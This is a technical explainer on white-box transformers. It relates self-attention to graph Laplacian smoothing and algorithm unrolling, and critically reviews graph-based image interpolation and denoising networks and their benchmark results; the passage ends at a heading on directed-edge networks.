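# Transformers as white-box models: self-attention as graph learning or as an optimisation step

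## Self-attention, graphs and networks built from algorithms

A white-box transformer is a neural network laid out like a transformer, in which each layer corresponds to one step of an algorithm its designers specified in advance. The ordinary transformer is the architecture behind most current language models and many image models. Engineers often call it a black box because training sets its millions or billions of parameters, and nobody assigned those parameters a role beforehand.

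Self-attention, the operation by which a transformer mixes information between the parts of its input, looks much like two older procedures. The first, a standard tool of signal processing, builds a graph of similarities and smooths data on it. The second takes a single step of an algorithm that minimises a stated function. White-box work starts from this resemblance. Some researchers use it to build new networks, and others argue that ordinary transformers already work this way.

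### Self-attention

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The network first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words in text and usually small patches in images. It turns each token into a vector, 512 numbers long in the original base model, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Every later layer takes in and outputs one vector per token.

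Call the vector of token i xᵢ. A self-attention operation has three learned matrices, the query matrix Q, the key matrix K and the value matrix V. It multiplies each token's vector by all three, which gives a query qᵢ = Qxᵢ, a key kᵢ = Kxᵢ and a value vᵢ = Vxᵢ. The affinity between token i and token j is the dot product of the query of i with the key of j, divided by the square root of their length d:

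eᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

A function called softmax then turns the affinities of token i into attention weights. It takes the exponential of each affinity and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one:

aᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(eᵢₗ)

The output for token i is the average of all the value vectors under these weights:

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The matrices Q, K and V are fixed after training, but the layer recomputes the attention weights from each input's tokens. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues divided by √d because they suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish and learning stalls. In the part of the network that produces text, the layer also sets each token's affinity to every later token to minus infinity, so later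 tokens get a weight of zero and each prediction depends only on what came before it.

A full transformer layer runs several attention operations, called heads, side by side, each with its own smaller query, key and value matrices. The original model had eight heads, with queries and keys of 64 numbers each. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies them by another learned matrix. It then adds the result to the input vector (a residual connection) and rescales the sum (layer normalisation). Next, a feed-forward layer takes each token's vector separately, multiplies it by a matrix, replaces negative entries with zero and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Another residual connection and normalisation follow. The original encoder, the half of the network that reads the input sentence, stacked six such layers.

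Transformer layers are compared to steps of an optimisation algorithm partly because the residual connection makes each layer look like an iteration, in which the new value is the old value plus a correction. The comparison also has to cover the heads, the value matrices, the normalisation and the feed-forward layer, as well as the attention weights.

### Graphs, Laplacians and smoothing

A weighted graph is a set of nodes in which the edge between nodes i and j has a weight wᵢⱼ (here non-negative) that expresses how strongly the two belong together. A signal on the graph assigns one number to each node. In the lecture slides *Self-Attention as Graph Filters*, Cheung (2025) gives the example of temperatures at weather stations in the 100 most populated American cities, with edge weights that shrink as the distance between stations grows.

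Three matrices describe such a graph. W holds the edge weights. D is diagonal and holds, for each node, the sum of the weights of its edges. Their difference L = D − W is the graph Laplacian. Its use comes from an identity for any signal x on an undirected graph, in which x' stands for the transpose of x and the sum counts every edge once:

x'Lx = Σ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

The expression is zero when the signal has the same value everywhere, and large when strongly connected nodes have very different values. A graph smoothness prior is the assumption that the expression is small for the true signal. This is reasonable for temperatures, since nearby cities tend to have similar weather.

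Now suppose that somebody measures a noisy signal y and wants to recover the clean one. The usual approach is to look for a signal x that stays close to y and is also smooth, by minimising

‖y − x‖² + μ x'Lx

where the positive number μ sets how much smoothness counts. At the minimum the derivative with respect to x is zero, so 2(x − y) + 2μLx = 0, or (I + μL)x = y, where I is the identity matrix. With non-negative edge weights L has no negative eigenvalues, which means that I + μL always has an inverse and there is exactly one solution:

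x = (I + μL)⁻¹ y

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Interpretable Transformer via Mixed Graph Algorithm Unrolling for Traffic Forecast*, start from this formula and interpret it as a low-pass filter. The eigenvectors of L are like the pure tones that make up a sound, and those with larger eigenvalues vary faster across the graph. The formula splits y into these components and multiplies the one with eigenvalue λ by 1/(1 + μλ), so a constant signal (λ = 0) is unchanged while fast variation shrinks.

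For example, suppose two nodes are joined by an edge of weight 1, their measurements are 4 and 0, and μ = 1. The solution is then 8/3 and 4/3. The average stays at 2 because the Laplacian has eigenvalue 0 for the pattern in which both nodes have the same value. The pattern in which they have opposite values has eigenvalue 2, so the difference is multiplied by 1/(1 + 2) and falls from 4 to 4/3.

Engineers often normalise the weights first. Dividing each row of W by its sum gives D⁻¹W, whose rows each add up to one and can serve as the probabilities of a random step to a neighbouring node. For this reason, I − D⁻¹W is called the random-walk Laplacian. Multiplying a signal by D⁻¹W replaces the value at each node with a weighted average of its neighbours' values.

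If the tokens are nodes and the edge from i to j has weight exp(eᵢⱼ), then the sum of row i of W is the denominator of the softmax, and the entries of D⁻¹W are the attention weights. At least on an undirected graph, one round of neighbour averaging is also one gradient step on the smoothness penalty ½x'Lx. The gradient of this penalty is Lx, and if each node moves against it with a step size of one over its own degree, the result is x − D⁻¹Lx, which equals D⁻¹Wx.

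The match with attention is looser than these two facts suggest. Attention averages token vectors only after a learned matrix has transformed them into value vectors, and the graph changes from layer to layer. The affinity of token i with token j also generally differs from that of j with i, so the graph is directed. Its Laplacian is therefore asymmetric, and Qi and colleagues point out that the decomposition into frequencies does not carry over directly to that case.

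### Algorithm unrolling

Many algorithms in signal processing repeat one step until the answer stops changing. Algorithm unrolling turns a fixed number of those repetitions into a neural network. In the general form described in *Algorithm Unrolling*, a review by Monga, Li and Eldar (2019), each iteration becomes a layer, so running data through the layers is the same as running the algorithm that many times. Step sizes, filter coefficients and other quantities that an engineer would otherwise set by hand or derive become the network's parameters, and training adjusts them on examples. Monga, Li and Eldar call the result a "parameter optimized algorithm". It usually needs fewer parameters and less training data than a generic network, because the algorithm already contains much of what people know about the problem.

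The first example came from Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*. Sparse coding describes an input y, for instance a small patch of an image, as a combination of a few patterns from a large collection. The patterns are the columns of a matrix M, called the dictionary, and the code z says how much of each pattern to use. The best code minimises

½‖y − Mz‖² + α‖z‖₁

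where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z. The first term asks for an accurate reconstruction and the second for a code with many zeros.

A standard method for this problem is iterative soft-thresholding, or ISTA. It starts from z = 0 and repeats the update

z ← h(By + Sz), with B = M'/c and S = I − M'M/c

where c is a constant at least as large as the biggest eigenvalue of M'M. The expression in brackets is a gradient step on the reconstruction error. The function h then moves every entry towards zero by the threshold α/c and sets to zero any entry smaller than the threshold. ISTA does reach the best code, but slowly, and a recognition system would have to run it on every patch of every image.

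Gregor and LeCun kept the ISTA update and had a network learn its parameters. Their version is called LISTA, for learned ISTA.

| Part of the method | ISTA | LISTA |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the update | h(By + Sz) | the same |
| Number of updates | as many as it takes to converge | a small number, chosen before training |
| Matrices B and S | formulas in the dictionary M | learned from examples |
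| Threshold in h | α/c | learned, one for each entry of the code |

To train the network, they computed the best codes for many image patches with a slow conventional method, then adjusted B, S and the thresholds to bring the network's output as close as possible to those codes. On patches of 10 by 10 pixels with codes of 100 entries, one iteration of LISTA gave a squared error of 1.50, while one iteration of FISTA, a faster relative of ISTA, gave 21. FISTA needed 18 iterations to match one iteration of LISTA, and 35 when the codes had 400 entries.

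The network is faster than ISTA but less general. Gregor and LeCun explain that it only has to do well on inputs like those in its training set, whereas ISTA works for any input. They also don't guarantee that the network would reach the best code if run for more steps than it was trained for. Because training changes B and S freely, there may be no dictionary M from which the two formulas would produce them. The layer still has the form of an ISTA step, but it may no longer be a step towards the minimum of the original function.

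In *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding*, Ablin, Moreau and colleagues (2019) found one case in which a trained network keeps its link to the original algorithm. They studied a version of LISTA whose layers keep the true dictionary alongside a learned matrix. They proved that if such a network converges to the minimiser of the sparse-coding function as it gets deeper, its last layers must be ISTA steps with learned step sizes. The theorem applies only to networks that solve the stated problem in this sense, and it doesn't constrain the early layers. The training objective also matters. Gregor and LeCun trained their network to match codes computed in advance, while Ablin and colleagues trained theirs to lower the sparse-coding function itself and showed that the outputs of such networks approach its minimum as depth increases. They also proposed a stricter design that learns only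 one step size per layer.

Most later designs instead follow the algorithm more loosely. Many give each layer its own parameters, which makes training easier and often improves results. Monga and colleagues caution that such networks depart slightly from the original algorithm and may not keep its convergence guarantees. They add that unrolling is "not uniquely defined", because the designer chooses which algorithm to start from and which of its quantities to train.

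Ordinary training evaluates only the final output, so nothing in it makes each intermediate layer improve on the answer from the one before. *Unrolled Graph Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (2025) identifies this problem and adds training constraints that require progress from layer to layer on average. *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks* (2023) had earlier used similar constraints. Average progress does not guarantee progress on every input, however. In *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026), the constraints on RoBERTa, a transformer language model, required each layer to cut the loss by a fifth on average. On test examples from IMDb, a collection of film reviews, the median layer came close, with a loss 0.82 times that of the layer before. But the loss fell on only 70.8% of the layer steps, even though the model was explicitly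 trained to reduce it from layer to layer.

### Unrolled networks on a given graph

Researchers applied unrolling to graphs before anyone connected it with attention. In *Graph Unrolling Networks*, Chen, Eldar and Zhao (2020) built networks that remove noise from signals on a graph, such as temperatures at weather stations or traffic on the streets of New York. They started with a general denoising problem that includes the Laplacian penalty above as a special case, and unrolled an algorithm that solves it by updating several variables in turn. Their network replaces the algorithm's fixed graph filter with a trainable one.

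The user supplies the graph. The network can adjust the strength of an edge between two nodes, but only as a function of their positions in the graph, which come from the eigenvectors of the matrix of edge weights. The function's parameters are learned from data, but the signal is never an input to it. Chen and colleagues contrast this with graph attention networks, which adapt attention to graph data and use edge weights that depend on the signals.

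When denoising a single smooth signal, Chen and colleagues' networks had an error about 40% lower than that of Laplacian denoising and about 60% lower than that of graph wavelets, another classical method. Chen and colleagues call the networks interpretable because they follow the steps of an analytical algorithm. But the networks they tested had only one unrolled layer, so the good results come from a single iteration with trained parts and are little evidence of how a long run of the algorithm would perform.

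Do, Eftekhar and colleagues (2024) observe in *Interpretable Lightweight Transformer via Unrolling of Learned Graph Smoothness Priors* that work of this kind typically took the graph as given and trained everything else. Their network instead computes the graph from its input data and uses that computation in place of attention.

### What "interpretable" means, and two separate claims

Papers in this field call their networks interpretable, and Cheung goes as far as "100% mathematically interpretable". Qi and colleagues define this narrow sense of the word in a footnote, where "each neural layer corresponds to an iteration of an optimization algorithm" and the algorithm minimises a mathematically defined objective. By this definition, a network is interpretable if one can say which function its layers are meant to reduce and which step each layer takes.

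Many readers would expect more than that from the word. Somebody may know that a layer smooths traffic speeds over a graph without knowing why the graph ties one road so strongly to another, because the edge weights come from features that the network learned. Qi and colleagues also claim that their learned graphs reveal patterns that influence traffic. Vaswani and colleagues expressed a similar hope in 2017, when they suggested that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" and reported that many heads seemed to follow the grammar and meaning of sentences. The footnote's definition does not address whether either kind of weight explains a particular prediction, which is an empirical question.

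Results also differ in which networks they concern. The design claim is that a module derived from an algorithm can replace attention in a purpose-built network. The descriptive claim is that attention in ordinary trained transformers already performs a step of that algorithm. Do and colleagues present their work as design, writing that other researchers analyse existing transformers while their own networks have layers that are "interpretable by construction".

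Researchers can test the design claim by building the network and comparing it with a transformer on the same task. If a graph-based network fills in missing pixels as well as a transformer does, with a small fraction of the parameters, then the task does not require large query, key and value matrices. This result would not show how the transformer fills in the pixels, because two quite different computations can produce the same image.

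The reverse inference also fails. Even if measurements show that every attention layer in a trained transformer lowers a certain function, a network derived from that function alone could perform badly if the transformer's performance depends on something the function leaves out, such as the feed-forward layers.

Evidence for the descriptive claim has to come from trained transformers. A researcher can compute the proposed function after each layer and see whether it falls, or check whether the trained matrices meet the conditions the derivation assumes. Algebra alone is not enough. Attention weights form a row-normalised graph even in an untrained transformer with random matrices, so this property is not evidence of what a transformer learns to compute.

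## An image-interpolation network with a learned graph in place of attention

Most digital cameras measure only one colour at each pixel, red, green or blue, and software has to estimate the other two from nearby pixels. Do and colleagues built their network for this task, called demosaicking, and for filling in pixels that are missing altogether. The network alternates between a graph learning module, which computes how similar nearby pixels are, and a solver, which fills in the missing values so that the image is as smooth as possible on that graph. They argue that the graph learning module is a variant of self-attention, which would make the network a kind of transformer.

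Other researchers had already combined graph penalties with convolutional networks, which apply the same small learned filters at every position in an image. *Deep Graph Laplacian Regularization for Robust Denoising of Real Images* (2019) describes such a combination for removing noise from photographs. Do and colleagues list the link to self-attention as their first contribution.

### Solving for the missing pixels

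Treat every pixel as a node of a graph, and let x hold the values of the full image. The measured values form a shorter vector y, and a matrix H of zeros and ones picks the corresponding entries out of x. Given a graph with Laplacian L, the task is to

minimise x'Lx subject to Hx = y

In denoising, smoothness competes with closeness to the measurements. Here the measured pixels keep their values exactly, and smoothness decides only the rest. Do and colleagues add a Lagrange multiplier for each measured pixel, collect the multipliers in a vector ν and set all derivatives to zero, which gives a linear system:

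2Lx + H'ν = 0
Hx = y

The lower line fixes the measured pixels. In the rows of the upper line that belong to unmeasured pixels, H'ν is zero, so Lx has to be zero there as well. With the subscript m for measured and u for unmeasured pixels, these rows become

Lᵤᵤxᵤ = −Lᵤₘy

This has exactly one solution if all edge weights are positive and the graph is connected. Written out for a single unmeasured pixel i, it is

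xᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

At the solution, each missing pixel is the weighted average of its neighbours, some of which may also be missing. An attention layer computes such an average once, whereas the solver searches for pixel values that satisfy all the averages simultaneously.

Do and colleagues solve the system with conjugate gradient, an iterative method that only needs repeated multiplication by the Laplacian L. They connect each pixel only to others in a 5 by 5 window, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of pixels, whereas attention between all pairs of pixels would grow with the square of that number. They also interpret the solution as a low-pass filter. A plain Laplacian has an eigenvalue of zero, so L needs a small addition to its diagonal to have an inverse. If it has one, the last operation in the formula for x is multiplication by L⁻¹, which scales a component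 with eigenvalue λ by 1/λ, so slow variation across the graph dominates the result.

Their other version of the network replaces the squares in x'Lx with absolute values:

Σ wᵢⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ|

This is the graph total variation. The Laplacian penalty squares differences, so it penalises one large jump much more than several small ones with the same total, and tends to smear a sharp edge over several pixels. Total variation penalises a single jump of 10 as much as ten jumps of 1, so sharp edges are more likely to remain.

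The absolute values make the problem a linear programme, so solving a single linear system is no longer enough. Do and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a hard problem into easier ones and solves them in turn. Each round solves a linear system much like the one above, sets the negative entries of an auxiliary vector to zero, and updates the multipliers. A transformer's feed-forward layer also sets negative entries to zero between its two matrices. Do and colleagues suggest that this more intricate algorithm is better suited to unrolling.

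### Computing the graph from the image

So far the graph was given. To compute it, the graph learning module assigns each pixel i a short feature vector fᵢ and sets the weight of the edge between two pixels to

wᵢⱼ = exp(−(fᵢ − fⱼ)'M(fᵢ − fⱼ))

M is a learned matrix, unrelated to the dictionary of sparse coding, that determines how much each feature counts. It is positive semi-definite, so the squared distance in the exponent is never negative. Pixels with equal features get an edge of weight 1, and the weight falls towards zero as their features differ more.

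The bilateral filter, an older image-processing tool, fits this formula. Its features are a pixel's position and colour, and M is a diagonal matrix with one number for distance in the image and another for difference in colour. Do and colleagues used the same features in an untrained version of their algorithm. In the trained version, a four-layer convolutional network instead computes 12 features per pixel for each graph.

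For a small example, take three pixels with the single features 0, 0.5 and 2, and let M = 1. The weights are

w₁₂ = exp(−0.25) ≈ 0.779
w₂₃ = exp(−2.25) ≈ 0.105
w₁₃ = exp(−4) ≈ 0.018

Suppose the outer pixels have measured values of 10 and 20 and the middle one is missing. With the plain Laplacian, its value is (0.779 × 10 + 0.105 × 20) / (0.779 + 0.105), or about 11.2. This is close to pixel 1's value because the two pixels have similar features. Under total variation, the middle value would be exactly 10, because each unit it moved towards 20 would add 0.779 to the penalty and subtract only 0.105.

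The full network stacks five blocks. In each block, four graph learning modules work in parallel, like attention heads. Each module computes a graph from the current image, and a solver runs on each graph. The block then passes a weighted average of the four results to the next block as the new image. In the total-variation network, every solver runs five rounds of ADMM with ten conjugate-gradient steps in each. Training adjusts the feature networks, the matrices M and a few solver parameters.

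### From feature distances to attention weights

Do and colleagues compare the two operations by treating the negative squared distance as the affinity in the softmax. Dividing each edge weight by the sum of the weights at pixel i then gives numbers that they call "essentially the same as attention weights". Multiplying out the distance shows how close the match is:

(fᵢ − fⱼ)'M(fᵢ − fⱼ) = fᵢ'Mfᵢ − 2fᵢ'Mfⱼ + fⱼ'Mfⱼ

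The edge weight is therefore a product of two factors:

wᵢⱼ = exp(−fᵢ'Mfᵢ) · exp(2fᵢ'Mfⱼ − fⱼ'Mfⱼ)

The factor exp(−fᵢ'Mfᵢ) does not depend on j. It appears in every weight of row i, so it cancels when the row is divided by its sum. What remains, with pᵢⱼ for the normalised weight, is

pᵢⱼ = exp(2fᵢ'Mfⱼ − fⱼ'Mfⱼ) / Σₗ exp(2fᵢ'Mfₗ − fₗ'Mfₗ)

Since M is positive semi-definite, it can be written as B'B for some matrix B. Let kᵢ = √2·Bfᵢ. Then 2fᵢ'Mfⱼ is the dot product kᵢ · kⱼ, and fⱼ'Mfⱼ is half the squared length of kⱼ. The normalised edge weights are a softmax over the affinities

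eᵢⱼ = kᵢ · kⱼ − ½‖kⱼ‖²

This is dot-product attention in which each pixel's query and key are the same vector, with a correction for the key's length. If all keys have the same length, the correction cancels, leaving only the dot product.

The correction can change which neighbour gets more weight. In the three-pixel example, the middle pixel has affinities of 0 with pixel 1 and −2 with pixel 3, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Without the correction, the affinities would be 0 and 2, and pixel 3 would get the weight of 0.88 because its key is longer, even though its features are further from the middle pixel's.

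Ordinary attention does not have these restrictions. Its query and key matrices differ, so a token can give a large weight to tokens unlike itself, as a verb might to its subject. A weight based on distance can be this large only if the feature network gives both tokens similar features, and before normalisation it is the same in both directions. The softmax in ordinary attention also runs over all tokens, including the token itself, while the graph's sum covers only a pixel's neighbours in the window.

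Do and colleagues mention the neighbourhoods, and they also wrongly state that their normalised weights, unlike attention weights, are symmetric. Before normalisation wᵢⱼ equals wⱼᵢ, but normalisation divides them by different sums. In the example, the weight from pixel 1 to pixel 2 is 0.779/0.797, or about 0.98, and the weight back is 0.779/0.884, or about 0.88. Between pixels 2 and 3, the weights are 0.12 in one direction and 0.85 in the other. An illustration in their appendix has normalised weights of 1/2 and 3/5 on the same edge. In *Unrolling Plug-and-Play Gradient Graph Laplacian Regularizer for Image Restoration*, a related project from the same laboratory, Cai, Cheung and Chen (2024) note that the row-normalised Laplacian is not symmetric and build a symmetric penalty from it.

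The error affects one of Do and colleagues' conclusions. Because their networks did about as well as transformers, they infer that the directionality of attention does not seem to help, at least in image interpolation. But the networks differ in many other ways, including their size and the whole solver, and no experiment changes only the direction of the weights. (The laboratory later used directed graphs for traffic and graphs with negative edges for brain signals.)

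The solvers use symmetric matrices, which they get by altering the weights that match attention. For the total-variation network, Do and colleagues put the row-normalised weights into a matrix with one row per directed edge and multiply it by its transpose. In the resulting Laplacian, the edge between i and j has strength pᵢⱼ² + pⱼᵢ². In the example, the middle pixel's attention weight on pixel 1 is more than 7 times its weight on pixel 3, but in this Laplacian its edge to pixel 1 is only about 2.3 times as strong as its edge to pixel 3.

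The Laplacian network normalises differently, dividing wᵢⱼ by the square root of the product of the two pixels' sums. The resulting weights are symmetric, but their rows no longer add up to one, so they are not a softmax. The middle pixel would come out at about 15.7 instead of 11.2, and if both outer pixels had the value 10, at about 12.5 instead of 10. This distortion disappears only where neighbouring pixels have equal sums.

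So attention weights closely match row-normalised edge weights, but the match extends to the filled-in pixels only with the plain Laplacian, as in the worked example. Neither of the networks Do and colleagues describe averages pixels with exactly those weights.

Later descriptions of the result make stronger claims than the original. The 2024 paper mostly calls graph learning "akin to" self-attention, whereas Cheung wrote in slides from 2025 that normalised graph learning "is a self-attention mechanism!" *Deep Unrolling of Lanczos-based Laplacian Eigensolver for Crop Classification in Satellite Images* (2026) likewise describes it as "a form of self-attention". The expansion above supports only the narrower claim that normalised graph learning is one restricted kind of attention. It does not imply that the attention in ordinary transformers obeys those restrictions.

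In *Unrolling Lanczos for Ideal Low-pass Graph Filter Approximation*, Eftekhar, Cheung and colleagues (2026) go further and conclude that unrolling a graph filter "results in a transformer". They unroll a method for approximating an ideal low-pass filter, which keeps all components below a cutoff and removes the rest. They report that the trained version comes closer to the ideal filter than the classical method does, including on similarity graphs learned for two language tasks. This result concerns how well a network can apply such a filter and leaves open whether language transformers apply one.

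### Averaging without a value matrix

The network that Do and colleagues built has no value matrix. Once the graph is known, the smoothness penalty determines the missing pixels, and the solver works directly on pixel values. This suits interpolation because its input and output are the same kind of quantity, and an average of nearby brightness values is itself a plausible brightness. A network that predicts the next word from word vectors cannot rely on either property.

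Cheung interprets the value matrix as setting the response of a graph filter, and contrasts it with a low-pass filter derived from optimisation with "no learning!" That description fits the formula, but the trained network does learn its filter's response, using a handful of numbers instead of a large matrix. Conjugate gradient normally recomputes its step size and momentum at every step from the remaining error. In the unrolled version, both are learned parameters that stay the same for every image after training. Ten steps with these fixed coefficients apply a polynomial in the Laplacian to the solver's input, and the coefficients shape that polynomial.

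### Performance on missing colours and missing pixels

Do and colleagues trained their networks on 10,000 patches of 64 by 64 pixels from DIV2K, a set of high-resolution photographs, and tested them on three standard image collections, McM, Kodak and Urban100. They scored the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of the error in decibels. Higher is better, and a gain of 3 dB means the squared error falls by about half.

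For demosaicking, they compared the networks with two sizes of RSTCANet, the model from *Residual Swin Transformer Channel Attention Network for Image Demosaicing* (2022). RSTCANet belongs to the Swin family of transformers, which compute attention within small windows of the image. Its designers wanted a lighter alternative to earlier networks. Every trained model had 30 passes through the same training patches.

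| Demosaicking method | Parameters | McM | Kodak | Urban100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear interpolation | none | 29.71 | 28.22 | 24.18 |
| Menon (2007, no neural network) | none | 32.68 | 38.00 | 31.87 |
| RSTCANet-B | 931,763 | 34.85 | 38.75 | 32.82 |
| RSTCANet-S | 3,162,211 | 35.84 | 39.81 | 33.87 |
| Graph Laplacian, untrained | none | 29.39 | 27.50 | 23.13 |
| Total variation, untrained | none | 30.43 | 28.66 | 24.91 |
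| Graph Laplacian, unrolled | 323,410 | 36.09 | 37.88 | 33.60 |
| Total variation, unrolled | 323,435 | 36.59 | 39.11 | 34.01 |

The total-variation network beats the smaller transformer on all three collections with about a third of its parameters. The larger transformer has almost ten times as many parameters as the total-variation network, which still beats it by 0.75 dB on McM and 0.14 dB on Urban100 but trails it by 0.70 dB on Kodak. Their averages over the three collections differ by 0.06 dB, and Do and colleagues give no error bars. The comparison does not include a third version of the transformer, RSTCANet-L.

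On Kodak, the Laplacian network scores 0.87 dB below the smaller transformer and slightly below Menon's 2007 method, although Do and colleagues write that both of their networks did better than that transformer. The Laplacian network has only 25 fewer parameters than the total-variation network, so the 1.23 dB gap between them on Kodak must come mostly from the choice of penalty and solver. *Constructing an Interpretable Deep Denoiser by Unrolling Graph Laplacian Regularizer* (2024), on a sister network for removing noise, calls the choice of algorithm the crux of unrolling.

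For the other task, Do and colleagues kept one pixel in four and removed all the colour values from the rest. They trained each model for 15 passes and scored it only on the brightness channel.

| Interpolation method | Parameters | McM | Kodak | Urban100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic interpolation | none | 29.01 | 26.75 | 22.95 |
| MAIN | 10,942,977 | 32.72 | 28.23 | 25.46 |
| SwinIR-lightweight | 904,744 | 32.24 | 28.62 | 25.08 |
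| Total variation, untrained | none | 30.41 | 28.05 | 24.26 |
| Graph Laplacian, unrolled | 319,090 | 33.31 | 29.10 | 25.94 |
| Total variation, unrolled | 319,115 | 33.36 | 29.08 | 26.12 |

In this experiment, both graph networks lead on every collection. The paper's claim that the network needs only 3% of the parameters of the state of the art also comes from here. The 3% is relative to MAIN, a large multi-scale network from 2020. The graph network has about 35% as many parameters as SwinIR-lightweight, the transformer in the table. SwinIR-lightweight also does better than MAIN on Kodak, so MAIN is a poor stand-in for the best available model. MAIN's structural similarity, a measure of how well local patterns match, is also oddly lower than that of bicubic interpolation on McM and Kodak, although its PSNR is much higher.

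All these comparisons used little training data, which favours small networks. Do and colleagues varied the number of training patches and found their largest advantage over RSTCANet-B when there were few. They explained that a model with more parameters generally needs more data. This advantage is useful where data are scarce, but the comparisons don't show which network would be better after long training on a large collection.

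They also tested whether the networks cope with images unlike their training data by adding random noise to the McM images and running the demosaicking models, which had been trained only on clean images.

| Standard deviation of the noise | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSTCANet-B | 28.01 | 22.70 | 19.34 | 15.03 |
| Graph Laplacian, unrolled | 28.24 | 22.84 | 19.49 | 15.20 |
| Total variation, unrolled | 28.31 | 22.89 | 19.56 | 15.38 |

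Do and colleagues count this as evidence of robustness because their networks are ahead at every noise level. But the total-variation network leads by only 0.19 to 0.35 dB, compared with 1.74 dB on clean images, so noise removed most of its advantage. The absolute scores suggest that this happened because all three models mostly passed the noise on. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, noise with a standard deviation of 10 limits an otherwise perfect image to about 28.1 dB, and a standard deviation of 50 limits it to about 14.2 dB. Their scores are close to those values, as expected of a method designed to keep the measured pixels unchanged.

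The design claim holds for these tasks, but they are a mild test of it because demosaicking may not need attention. Fan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Deep Demosaicing with Spatially Downsampled Isotropic Networks*, built a demosaicking network from convolutions alone. On a harder colour pattern than the one Do and colleagues used, it averaged 37.64 dB over five image collections, against 36.83 dB for the transformer Restormer, with less than half the computation. Adding a simple form of attention, which rescales whole feature channels, made their network worse. If demosaicking can do without attention, a graph module that succeeds at it may not provide what attention contributes in other tasks.

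### A related network for noise, blur and missing pixels

Cai and colleagues extended the approach to more kinds of damage. The ordinary Laplacian penalty favours regions of uniform brightness, but their penalty, the gradient graph Laplacian regulariser, measures smoothness in the differences between neighbouring pixels. Where brightness rises steadily, these differences are equal and their penalty is zero, so the method can restore gradual changes in brightness, such as the shading on a wall, without breaking them into steps.

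The network has ten layers, each with a graph learning module and a solver. The researchers trained it and Restormer on artificial noise, then compared the two on that noise and on photographs with real camera noise. They also built a variant that uses a single optimised graph for all layers, to find out how much the repeated graph learning contributes.

| PSNR in dB | Restormer | One graph for all layers | New graph in each layer |
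|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial noise, standard deviation 15 | 34.39 | 33.91 | 34.15 |
| Artificial noise, standard deviation 50 | 28.59 | 27.95 | 28.18 |
| Real noise, RENOIR photographs | 29.55 | 30.26 | 30.38 |
| Real noise, Nam-CC15 photographs | 35.32 | 36.06 | 36.26 |
| Parameters (millions) | 26.11 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

Restormer performs better on the noise it was trained for, but the graph network, with less than 1% of the parameters, does better on real noise. This reversal is much better evidence of robustness than Do and colleagues' noise test, although the two sets of photographs contain only 10 and 15 images. The single-graph variant has most of the advantage on real noise, so the robustness seems to come mainly from the smoothness penalty and the small number of parameters, and less from the repeated graph learning that Cai and colleagues liken to attention.

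The network is small but slow. Cai and colleagues found that it took about 9 seconds to process an image of 480 by 320 pixels, compared with 0.28 seconds for Restormer, even though it needs only about a thirtieth of the arithmetic operations. They attribute its slowness to the lack of efficient software for multiplying by sparse matrices.

Cai and colleagues also solved the same minimisation problem with four algorithms: conjugate gradient alone, and ADMM with one, two or four auxiliary variables. On a fixed graph, all four would produce the same image if run to convergence. As trained networks with the same number of parameters (in millions, to two decimal places), they scored 33.92, 34.08, 34.12 and 34.15 dB respectively on the weaker artificial noise. Cai and colleagues attribute the improvement to the additional quantities that training can adjust. The differences are small, but the stated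 objective cannot explain them because all four networks share it.

### What the algorithm leaves unexplained

These networks are interpretable in the narrow sense, which does not cover the edge weights. In the untrained version of Do and colleagues' algorithm, two pixels have a strong edge when they are close together and similar in colour. In the trained version, the edge is strong when a convolutional network gives both pixels similar features. Each pixel's features are 12 numbers, and nothing in the algorithm determines what they represent.

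That convolutional network contains nearly all the trained parameters. Four layers with 48 feature maps and 3-by-3 filters need about 64,000 parameters for a colour image. Each of the five blocks has one such network, and together these contain roughly 318,000 of the interpolation network's 319,115 parameters. The rest are in the solvers and the matrices M.

Training also accounts for most of the quality in demosaicking. The untrained total-variation algorithm is barely better than bilinear interpolation, and the trained network scores 6 to 10.5 dB higher than that algorithm. The two differ in their features, M and the solver's coefficients, so the scores do not separate the contributions of these three. Given the parameter counts, the features are the most likely source of the improvement. In Cai and colleagues' network, each solver module also has a second learned convolutional network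 that filters the image directly before the graph step.

A further difficulty is that each block minimises a different function, because it computes new graphs, and so a new Laplacian, from the current image. Even if every block solves its own problem correctly, no single function need decrease from start to finish. Suppose that in the three-pixel example the first block sets the middle pixel to 11.2, and the next module then assigns the features 0, 1 and 2. The middle pixel is now equally similar to both neighbours, so the solver moves it to 15. This minimises the new penalty but raises the penalty on the first graph from about 11.1 to 23.9.

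Describing each layer as an iteration of an optimisation algorithm is therefore accurate within a block but doubtful for the whole network. The description would hold throughout if the edge weights followed from one fixed objective, as they do in some energy functions proposed for transformers, but in Do and colleagues' network the weights come from separately trained feature networks. The experiments measure the quality of the final image and don't track any penalty from block to block.

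Cai and colleagues' single-graph variant gives a rough idea of how much a constant objective would reduce performance, because a fixed graph keeps the penalty fixed. The variant scores 0.1 to 0.25 dB lower than the full network when removing noise, and around 0.5 dB lower when filling in missing pixels or removing blur. Part of the gap may be due to its size, since it has 0.09 million parameters and the full network has 0.23 million.

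## Networks with directed and negative edges: traffic forecasting and brain signals

The edges in Do and colleagues' image network are all positive and undirected, so they can express only that two nodes should have similar values. Later networks from the same laboratory use directed edges for traffic forecasting, because the traffic on a road at eight o'clock depends on the traffic at half past seven, but not the other way round. They use negative edges for brain signals, because two electrodes on a scalp can record signals that move in opposite directions.

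### A smoothness penalty that keeps direction

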